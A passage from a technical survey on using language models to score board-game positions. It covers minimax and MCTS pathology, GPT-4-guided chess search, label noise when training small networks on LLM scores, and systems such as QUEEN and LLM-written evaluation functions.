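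- If Black has only one winning reply after each move, the program misjudges each of Black's positions when it underrates the winning reply and correctly rates the losing one. That happens 0.1 × 0.9 = 9% of the time. It then takes White's position for a win if it has misjudged either of them, with a probability of 1 − 0.91² = 17%.
- If both of Black's replies win, the program has to underrate both of them to misjudge Black's position, which happens 0.1² = 1% of the time. It then misjudges White's position with a probability of 1 − 0.99² = 2%.

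The same evaluator becomes less accurate in the first case and more accurate in the second. Search helps when a good position usually leads to several good positions, because one misjudged reply then has little effect on the result.

Nau (1982) demonstrated both outcomes in *An Investigation of the Causes of Pathology in Games*. The first game, which came from Judea Pearl, starts with a board of randomly placed ones and zeros. Two players take turns cutting the board in half and discarding one half, and the last square decides the winner. The evaluator counts the ones still on the board. Nau's second game has the same moves, but each square depends on the sum of the random +1 and −1 steps along the line of play leading to it, so closely related positions tend to have similar values.

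The table gives the chance of choosing correctly ten moves from the end, when one move wins and the other loses:

| Search depth | Pearl's game | Game with similar neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67% | 88% |
| 2 | 67% | 90% |
| 4 | 66% | 93% |
| 6 | 65% | 96% |
| 8 | 58% | 98% |
| 9 or 10 | 100% | 100% |

Guessing would be right 50% of the time, so by depth 8 the search in Pearl's game has lost more than half of its advantage over guessing. At depths 9 and 10 the search is always right because it reaches positions that the evaluator always evaluates correctly. Pathology can occur even when the evaluator improves towards the end of the game. In Pearl's game, a search of depth 1 is right 67% of the time ten moves from the end and 90% of the time four moves from the end, yet deeper search still does harm.

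A search also benefits from exact scores for finished games. *An Explanation of and Cure for Minimax Pathology* (Abramson, 1985) links minimax pathology, in which searching deeper leads to worse decisions, to games in which every line ends at the same depth. The pathology disappeared when the evaluation function recognised certain forced wins earlier. In chess, checkmate can occur at different depths, and a program can detect it exactly. The program should therefore score finished games itself and use a language model only for unfinished ones.

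In chess, deeper search has long produced better play. The most common explanation, according to *Pathology in Heuristic Search*, is that nearby positions in real games depend on one another, which the early mathematical models left out. Nau, Luštrek and colleagues (2010), in *When is it better not to look ahead?*, found that pathology, where deeper search produces worse play, was most pronounced when games had many moves per position and little similarity between neighbouring positions, and the evaluator used few distinct scores. They found it in some parts of chess and some variants of Kalah, a game of moving seeds between pits, but not widely in real games.

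A model that scores chess positions in whole numbers from 0 to 10 meets two of these conditions, because chess has about 30 moves per position and the scores take only eleven values. Similarity between neighbouring positions protects it, but the degree of similarity varies. Nguyen and Ramanujan used Stockfish to measure how often a move other than the best one changes which side is ahead. In 40–50% of the positions they sampled, more than nine tenths of the alternatives did so. This overstates the danger, because even a drop from +10 to −10 centipawns counts as a change.

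MCTS can suffer from pathology too. Nguyen and Ramanujan built artificial games in which they could set how often an inferior move in a won position lost the game, and ran 500 games for each setting. When every such move lost, longer searches did worse with every evaluator, exploration constant (c) and number of moves they tried. When half of them lost, the effect almost disappeared. They also proved that a perfect evaluator would not prevent this decline if c were large enough. The search then spreads across the whole tree, where the share of won positions below a good move approaches the share below a bad one, so the moves' average scores become almost equal even though every individual score is correct. The value of c in the proof is unrealistically large, but the same decline occurred in their experiments at much lower values.

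They advise plotting the quality of decisions against the size of the search. Anyone using a prompted evaluator could do this on solved positions before running a deep search.

### Chess with GPT-4's positional scores

Guo, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Play Games?*, used GPT-4 in two ways in an MCTS chess program. First, the program prompted GPT-4 for the best move 20 times in each position, at a temperature of 0.7, and searched only the moves it suggested. Second, GPT-4 scored the positions that the search reached at a depth of 10, using a temperature of 0.

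The program valued each of these positions by adding two scores, both in centipawns. It calculated the material score itself, counting 100 for a pawn, 325 for a knight or bishop, 500 for a rook and 900 for a queen. GPT-4 therefore did not have to count pieces, and supplied only a score for features such as pawn structure, piece coordination and attacking chances. The program divided both scores by 1,000 and gave a finished game a value of 10 for the winner or 0 for a draw.

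With 50 simulations per search, the program played White against three levels of Stockfish. The percentages count a draw as half a win:

| Stockfish level | MCTS without GPT-4, 100,000 simulations | GPT-4 alone | GPT-4 with MCTS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 35% | 78% |
| 2 | 0% | 15% | 73% |
| 3 | 0% | 5% | 47% |

The combination clearly played better than GPT-4 alone, but these results don't show whether the positional scores contributed. One of the MCTS baselines used the same depth and material count, but it lacked both the positional scores and GPT-4's move suggestions. No baseline used the suggestions and the material count without the positional scores.

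Other experiments in the study suggest that much of the search's success came from the move suggestions. On chess puzzles, Guo and colleagues used GPT-3.5 only to suggest moves and took the value from the game's outcome. With 50 simulations, this method solved 74% of mate-in-three puzzles. Ordinary MCTS solved 1% with the same number of simulations and 33% with 10,000. On mate-in-eight puzzles, the GPT-3.5 method solved 43% and ordinary MCTS solved none.

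The scores were also too small to direct the search much. The exploration bonus in this program was 1.25 × √(N / n), while an extra pawn was worth only 0.1. With 50 visits to divide between two candidate moves, a lead of one pawn would change the split from 25–25 to about 26–24, and a lead of a queen would change it to about 36–14. The scores would still affect which move had the higher average at the end.

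Guo and colleagues also derived a limit on how far the final estimate can be from the true value. One term in that limit falls as the number of simulations grows, but another, γ^H × ε, does not change with the number of simulations. Here ε is the evaluator's largest error, H is the search depth and γ is a discount that makes later results count for less. Chess has no natural discount, and without one this term equals ε at any depth.

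### Gomoku squares without a search tree

Wang's Gomoku program plays the highest-scoring legal square near the model's suggested move, without considering the opponent's replies. The scores can therefore only change the move to a nearby square. Because the program doesn't search ahead, the noise calculation for a choice among several moves applies directly.

Wang's results come closer to isolating the effect of the scores, because they show the program before and after this step. Both times, human judges rated its play as poor, and it survived an average of seven moves against AlphaZero, which had learned the game by playing itself. The scores let the program finish its games but did not make it measurably stronger. With only eight games, and survival as the measure, a small improvement could have gone unnoticed. Later versions survived up to 12 moves, but only after a separate network was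 trained to choose the strategy in the prompt.

### Sudoku and the exploration constant

Herr, Rocktäschel and Raileanu (2025), in *LLM-First Search*, used prompted scores in MCTS for single-player puzzles. The model estimated the chance of solving the puzzle from each new position, from 0 to 1, and also gave a probability P to each available move. The program picked the move with the highest

Q + C × P × √N / (1 + n)

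where C is the exploration constant. Herr and colleagues tried three values of C with GPT-4o on two puzzles. One was Sudoku on a 4×4 grid. The other was Countdown, in which the player combines given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. They also tried best-first search, which always continues from the position with the highest score.

| Method | 4×4 Sudoku solved | Countdown with seven numbers solved |
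|---|---|---|
| MCTS, C = 0.5 | 100% | 32.6% |
| MCTS, C = 1.0 | 2.2% | 33.3% |
| MCTS, C = 2.5 | 0% | 24.4% |
| Best-first search | 41.1% | 11.1% |

Doubling C from 0.5 to 1.0 nearly eliminated success at Sudoku and left Countdown almost unchanged. By the formula, halving all of GPT-4o's scores would have had the same effect as doubling C. A change in the prompt's scoring range could therefore make such a program fail even if the model ranked the positions in the same order.

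A better model can also do worse with the same settings. With C at 0.5, o3-mini solved more of the Countdown puzzles than GPT-4o did, but fewer of the 4×4 Sudoku puzzles (90.5% compared with 100%). Herr and colleagues suspect that o3-mini overestimated the value of positions and so explored poorly. Their method drops the exploration formula and asks the model when to try another path. With GPT-4o, it solved 96.8% of the Sudoku puzzles and 47.4% of the Countdown ones.

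Again, no ablation isolates the effect of the scores, because every method in the study relied on the model's judgement and none replaced the position scores with a constant or a simple rule. The results also come from a different kind of problem. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Unifying Tree Search Algorithm and Reward Design for LLM Reasoning* that MCTS for language models usually has no opponent to model. A chess player needs an answer to every reply, not just the one working line that solves a puzzle.

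A literature search found no 2026 system in which a prompted model scores board positions inside minimax or MCTS. The closest is *LLM-Guided Monte Carlo Tree Search over Knowledge Graphs* (2026), which looks for chains of biological facts that could explain why a drug works against a disease. The model scores each unfinished chain from −1 to 1 and sees a few competing chains of similar length for comparison. Another version in the study replaces the model's scores with values calculated from the links in the graph. A similar test in chess would replace the model's scores with a material count while keeping the search and candidate moves the same.

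### What each score costs

Chess engines can play well despite errors in their evaluation functions partly because they can check so many positions. *Mixture of Masters* (2026), a study of chess language models, puts the number at millions per move. If a language model takes one second to score a position, an engine that examines a million positions a second is a million times faster.

Alpha-beta pruning reduces the number of scores that minimax needs. Once Black has one reply that makes a White move worse than an alternative, the program can skip Black's other replies to it. The result is the same as for full minimax. The table assumes 30 moves in every position and, for alpha-beta, that the program always examines the best moves first:

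| Half-moves ahead | Scores for full minimax | Fewest with alpha-beta | Time for the fewest at one second each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 30 | 30 seconds |
| 2 | 900 | 59 | 1 minute |
| 3 | 27,000 | 929 | 15 minutes |
| 4 | 810,000 | 1,799 | 30 minutes |

Real programs can't identify the best moves in advance, so they need more scores than this. Running calls in parallel saves time but doesn't reduce the number of calls. Wang's program took 150 seconds per move when it scored the squares one by one and 28 seconds when it scored them in parallel. Parallel calls also fit poorly with alpha-beta, which needs some scores before it can determine which others to skip.

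Reasoning greatly increases the number of tokens needed for each score. GPT-5 used an average of 14,823 tokens to judge a position in *ChessQA*. At that rate, a search that scored 50 positions would use about 740,000 tokens for one move, and averaging 16 calls for each position would bring the total to nearly 12 million. Guo and colleagues' design also uses tokens for move suggestions, since the program requests 20 for every position it searches.

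A literature search found no study that measured the price or time of prompting a language model for a score alongside that of getting a score from an engine. *Game Arena* (2026), which has leading language models play chess and other games against one another, reports tokens and costs per turn. Those figures are for choosing a move, which may take more or less work than scoring a position.

A program can avoid most of this computation if the language model does its work before the game. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) uses language models to find the playing algorithm beforehand. One of its programs, which combines search with a heuristic evaluation, scored 6.7% against Stockfish with 100 simulations and 4.7% with 1,600, a difference that could be due to chance. Another option is to train a small network on a language model's scores,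 so that the search can call the network instead.

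## Scores as training labels, and models trained to evaluate

A small network, called the student, can be trained to reproduce the scores that a language model, called the teacher, gives to board positions. The scores used in this way are called labels. Different errors matter in training than in choosing moves directly from the scores, because the student learns from thousands of scores and no single score decides a move.

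### How a student can become more accurate than its labels

Suppose that an extra bishop is worth an expected score of 0.75 in ordinary positions, and that a teacher's labels for such positions have independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.2. A student that minimises the average squared error gives one prediction for all the positions it can't tell apart, and the best such prediction is the average of their labels. The table shows the typical error of that average, first with random errors only and then with a teacher that also underrates the bishop by 0.10:

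| Labelled positions | Random errors only | Random errors and a bias of −0.10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.200 | 0.224 |
| 25 | 0.040 | 0.108 |
| 400 | 0.010 | 0.100 |
| 10,000 | 0.002 | 0.100 |

More labels remove the random errors and leave the bias untouched.

If a language model makes the same error every time it scores a certain position, that error acts as bias in a search but may act as noise when the scores are used to train a student model. If the language model misreads one board and overrates White, then misreads a similar board and overrates Black, the two errors largely cancel in what the student learns. The student can still learn errors that follow a pattern it can detect, such as consistently underrating sacrifices.

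Sign errors in the teacher's scores can shrink the student's evaluations or teach it the same errors. If the true score is +400 cp and the teacher gets the sign wrong in a random 20% of positions, the average label is 0.8 × 400 − 0.2 × 400 = +240 cp. The student underestimates the advantage but still gets the sign right. If the teacher gets the sign wrong only when Black is to move, the student can learn to do the same. The ends of a scale also create bias. On a scale from 0 to 1, any error on a position worth 1 is an underestimate, so errors there can't cancel.

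Khan and Misri (2026), in *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*, measured how two kinds of labelling error affect a small model that answers questions such as which department should handle a customer's message. A language model had written and labelled the 2,818 training examples. Khan and Misri replaced some of the training labels with either a random wrong option or the option most easily confused with the right one, and did not change the test labels. Without added errors, the model got 86.9% of the test questions right.

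| Labels replaced | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|
| 10%, at random | −0.2 points |
| 20%, at random | −3.4 points |
| 40%, at random | −8.7 points |
| 20%, with the confusable option | −7.4 points |

Each row comes from one training run. The researchers used the test questions to decide which options were confusable, and this may exaggerate the last figure. They also had a second language model label the test questions. On questions with named options, it disagreed with the first model 33 times and chose the confusable option in 16 of those cases, so real labelling errors seem to be partly systematic.

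A large enough student model can also memorise its labels, including the wrong ones. *Can VLM Pseudo-Labels Train a Time-Series QA Model That Outperforms the VLM?* (2025) summarises earlier findings that networks learn from the correct majority first and fit the wrong labels later. Whether they fit the wrong labels at all depends on how consistently those labels relate to the inputs.

A model trained on human chess games can outplay the people who played them. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained three models to predict the next move in games by players rated up to 1000, 1300 and 1500 respectively. At a temperature near 0, the first two models played at about 1500, well above anyone in their training data. Always choosing the most likely move works like a majority vote, so the model avoids blunders that only a few players would make. The third model did not surpass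 its players, which the researchers attribute to less variety in its data. They also prove that a model can surpass a single expert it learns from if the expert's mistakes are random. A single language model that labels every position resembles that expert, so whether a model trained on its labels can surpass it depends on how random its mistakes are.

### An Amazons program trained on GPT-4o-mini's scores

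*Resource-constrained Amazons chess decision framework integrating large language models and graph attention* (Qian, Li and colleagues, 2026) applied this idea to the Game of the Amazons. Each player has four pieces, called amazons, on a ten-by-ten board. On each turn, a player moves one amazon like a chess queen, then shoots from its new square at another square, which stays blocked for the rest of the game. A player who can't move loses. A position can have hundreds or even thousands of legal moves, and there are few records of expert games to learn from.

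The program gets its labels from GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, and learns from them in several stages:

1. GPT-4o-mini receives the rules, the board and the move just played. It returns two numbers from 0 to 1, one for the movement and one for the blocked square, with no other text. The prompt describes the aim as occupying space and restricting the opponent, and never states that a player who can't move loses.
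2. The researchers expect these scores to be noisy, so they don't use them as exact targets. For movements, a randomised procedure wanders through the search tree, going on to a later position with a probability of 0.8 and back to the previous one with a probability of 0.2. It converts the scores into probabilities of selecting each candidate. A simpler weighted random choice does this for the blocked squares.
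3. Two small networks, one for movements and one for blocked squares, learn to adjust five handcrafted features. Two features measure territory, as the share of squares that a player can reach sooner than the opponent. Two measure mobility, and one combines the distances to each square.
4. A graph attention network learns to score each candidate in the light of its neighbours in the search tree. This is the filter that is supposed to suppress the noise.

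During a game, the program uses the trained networks in MCTS. Each of the two feature networks reduces five numbers to three and expands them back to five, which takes 38 parameters if the layers have the usual bias terms. A network that small can't memorise thousands of noisy labels, so some averaging is almost inevitable. Its only information about the board is the five features.

Qian and colleagues played 200 games for each result:

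| Opponent | Positions searched | Program's wins |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 30 | 45.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 50 | 66.5% |
| Feature networks alone | 20 | 79.5% |
| Feature networks alone | 30 | 73.5% |
| Randomised selection alone | 20 | 58.5% |
| Randomised selection alone | 30 | 59.0% |
| Graph network alone | 20 | 62.0% |
| Graph network alone | 30 | 57.5% |

The margin of error is up to 7 percentage points either way, so the program was about level with its teacher when it searched 30 positions and clearly better when it searched 50.

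### Whether the filter removed the noise

Qian and colleagues conclude that graph-based filtering can effectively reduce the noise in GPT-4o-mini's labels, but they never measured how accurate the labels were before or after filtering. They report that the training loss for movements fell from about 0.04 to 0.01, and the final loss corresponds to a typical gap of 0.1 between the network's output and its target. This shows that the network learned its targets, but not that the targets were accurate. In the abstract, they also mention improvements of 15–56% in "decision accuracy", but they report only losses and win rates from their experiments.

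The comparisons with parts of the program also don't show whether GPT-4o-mini's judgement helped. The complete program plays better than its components, but every version relies on the same source of labels. No version learned from random numbers, a plain average of the five features or GPT-4o-mini's unfiltered scores. If random labels had produced an equally strong program, GPT-4o-mini's judgement would have contributed nothing.

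Search explains much of the result against the teacher. Increasing the search from 30 to 50 positions raised the win rate by 21.5 points with the same labels. GPT-4o-mini chose its moves without any search, and the researchers note that it may need more explicit prompting to keep track of the amazons and avoid illegal moves. The features also add knowledge that the teacher didn't supply, since counting the squares each side can reach first is already a reasonable way to judge an Amazons position. A fairer match would run the same search with GPT-4o-mini's own scores, or have the student play without search.

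The filter could plausibly reduce independent errors, because comparing a candidate with its neighbours is a form of averaging. It would not help if GPT-4o-mini overrated a whole group of related moves, since the neighbours would share the error. Qian and colleagues present the denoising as an interpretation. They acknowledge that handcrafted Amazons programs such as Invader still play better than theirs. They also mention that several smaller Amazons boards have been solved, so anyone could compare GPT-4o-mini's scores on those boards with exact values, before and after filtering.

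### A language model trained to output values

When a game has a strong engine, the engine can replace an unreliable source of training labels. In *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models*, Schultz, Adamek and colleagues (2024) trained a 2.7-billion-parameter model on only game data. The model uses the architecture of Google's Gemini models and plays chess, Connect Four, Hex and Chess960, a form of chess with shuffled starting positions. For chess and Chess960, Stockfish 16 provided about 75 billion values for individual moves as labels.

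The researchers converted each centipawn score to a winning percentage with the Lichess formula, then sorted the percentages into 64 buckets. Each bucket has its own token, so the model outputs a value as one token instead of a string of digits. If the buckets are equally wide, each covers about 17 centipawns near equality, far less than one step on a whole-number scale from 0 to 10.

As with prompted scores, a program can use either the likeliest bucket or an average weighted by the token probabilities. Using the average raised the model's estimated chess rating from 2875 to 2923. (A 400-point lead in such Elo ratings corresponds to an expected score of about 0.91.) Adding MCTS raised it further:

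| Search | Estimated rating | Average time per search |
|---|---|---|
| None, weighted average | 2923 | – |
| 100 simulations | 2988 | 40 seconds |
| 500 simulations | 3131 | 187 seconds |
| 2,000 simulations | 3209 | 729 seconds |

These ratings are on a blitz chess scale, but the versions with search could not reach them under blitz rules, which give each player only a few minutes for the whole game.

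The model also tracks the board, giving the correct position after a move in 99.6% of tests on randomly generated boards unlike any in normal play. Prompted models often reported kings that weren't there on Hu and colleagues' rotated boards. The two tests differ, but the contrast suggests that general-purpose models have difficulty with unfamiliar boards because of their training rather than their architecture.

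A language model can also produce good values as tokens without writing out any reasoning, if it has learned from billions of reliable examples. Prompted evaluators have had no such training. But such training needs an engine or solver to label the data, as Schultz and colleagues point out, and prompted scores would be most useful in games that lack one. Their model also can't hold a conversation or explain a value.

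### QUEEN and verdicts on follow-up positions

QUEEN, the system described in *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves*, joins a chess network from Leela Chess Zero to SmolLM3-3B, a small general-purpose language model. The chess network processes the position, and added connections pass its internal representations to the language model, which writes an analysis, a best move and an evaluation in pawns.

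The developers first taught the combined model to answer questions about pieces and legal moves. They then trained it on about 8,400 analyses by GPT-5.6-Sol, from which they had removed illegal moves and clear mistakes. After that, they improved it in seven rounds, each of which works like one step of minimax in words:

1. The model analyses a position and names three promising moves.
2. It analyses the position after each of those moves, and gives a verdict from the opponent's point of view.
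3. Another language model, Qwen3.8-27B, merges the three analyses into one for the original position. It has to choose the move with the lowest evaluation for the opponent.
4. The developers replace the number in the merged evaluation with Stockfish's, and train the model on the result.

They kept a merged analysis only if, according to Stockfish, its main line improved on the model's original main line. QUEEN's rating rose from 1782 before the first round to 2697 after the seventh. The table compares QUEEN with leading general-purpose models at high reasoning effort. The last column gives the share of 1,000 positions from human games in which the model's move lowered its expected result by less than 10 percentage points.

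| Player | Rating | Moves without a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Median grandmaster, Lichess blitz | 2730 | – |
| QUEEN | 2697 | 97.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2201 | 89.0% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 2071 | 86.8% |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 1822 | 73.6% |

Each model's rating comes from 32 games, so it could easily be off by 100 points. The order of Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6-Sol is uncertain, but QUEEN's lead over both is too large to be due to chance. The general-purpose models are far stronger than those of 2025, many of which struggled to finish a game against an opponent playing random moves.

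QUEEN's chess knowledge comes mostly from the chess network and Stockfish. When the developers replaced the chess network with a written list of the pieces, the model's rating before the seven rounds fell from 1782 to 514, the same as that of a model that lost every game. They also tried starting without GPT-5.6-Sol's analyses. In their place they used sentences generated from templates, which described lines chosen by engine search in terms of features such as material and king safety. The table shows the ratings for the rounds they reported:

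| Source of the first analyses | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 1782 | 2024 | 2187 | 2346 |
| Templates and engine search | 2115 | 2432 | 2476 | 2497 |

The template version was stronger throughout, so the gains did not require a leading language model's judgement. The comparison does not isolate the effect of GPT-5.6-Sol's scores, because the two sets of analyses also differ in style and in the lines they cover. The developers overwrote every later evaluation with Stockfish's number, which suggests that they did not consider the model's own numbers good enough to train on.

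### Evaluation functions written as code

A language model can also write a rule for scoring positions instead of scoring them itself. In Light, Cai and colleagues' *Strategist* (2024), GPT-3.5 writes a Python function that takes a position and returns a value for each player. One such function scores positions in GOPS, a game in which two players bid for prizes with cards from their hands. It predicts each player's final score by adding the points won so far to the total of the cards left in hand. Like Shannon's formula, it is readable but crude, since a high card wins nothing if the opponent plays a higher one.

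The system then improves the function by having versions of it play one another using MCTS. It selects the positions where the function's value differs most from the search's estimate and gives them to GPT-3.5, which suggests an improvement and writes it into a new version. The system tests this version in further games.

Light and colleagues compared feedback from self-play with comments from a language model acting as critic. In GOPS, functions developed through self-play led to an average win of 0.87 points and those developed with the critic to an average loss of 0.27, although results within each group varied by more than that difference. The gap was clearer in Avalon, a game of hidden roles, where the system wrote guides for what to say. The win rate was 88% with guides developed through self-play and 37% with those developed with the critic. Game results were therefore more useful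 feedback than the critic's comments, at least with a model as old as GPT-3.5.

Revisions can also make a function worse. In *Merge and Conquer* (2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrote an evaluation function for the number puzzle 2048 after every ten games. In early trials, the function improved and then deteriorated rapidly. The researchers therefore added a rollback step. After every five versions, the program selected one to continue from, favouring those with higher average scores.

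In *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models*, a more recent language model wrote evaluation functions directly from the rules of 19 games that the system had not trained on, including Amazons. A match between one of the Amazons functions and Qian and colleagues' program, with equal search, would show whether having a model score thousands of separate moves produces stronger play than having it write one formula.

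Evaluation code written by a model avoids several weaknesses of prompted scores. It takes almost no compute to run, its scores don't vary between calls, and a programmer can check that it treats both sides alike. But it contains only what the model could express as a formula, and a mistake in that formula produces the same error every time.

### Why playing strength is not proof of good scores

The papers on these systems all report playing strength, which is easier to measure than the accuracy of the scores. The two are related, but a program can play well with inaccurate scores. Search alone raised the rating of Schultz and colleagues' model by 286 points, although the model's scores stayed the same. Even without search, a program only needs to give the best move the highest score, so its scores can be far too high or too low.

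QUEEN's rating doesn't measure the accuracy of its final evaluations, because the model writes its best move first and would have played the same games if every evaluation had been wrong. Evaluations affect its play indirectly, by determining which moves the merged analyses recommend during training. Strong play also doesn't guarantee sound explanations. GPT-5.6-Sol scored the models' use of chess concepts from 1 to 5, giving QUEEN 2.76, Gemini 3.1 Pro 3.30 and itself 3.61, though it may favour its own style.

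Good scores can also produce bad play. Schultz and colleagues explain that a model with a large advantage may correctly value many moves at nearly 100% and then shuffle its pieces without giving checkmate. With 64 equal buckets, every position above about +1,125 cp would fall into the top one. They solved the problem by also training the model to name the engine's preferred move.

*Modular Discovery* tests every evaluation function with the same standard version of MCTS to separate the effects of search and evaluation, because an accurate evaluator can make a mediocre search look strong. In its matches against dedicated engines, the quality of the evaluator limited what search could achieve. The engines won nearly every game at medium and high settings.

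The scores also need to be tested separately against reference values. This would take little extra work for QUEEN, because its developers have already used Stockfish, searching a million positions at a time, to check the moves in 1,000 positions from human games. They could compare Stockfish's evaluations of those positions with QUEEN's closing evaluations, and with those of Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6-Sol, which answered a prompt asking for the same kind of number.
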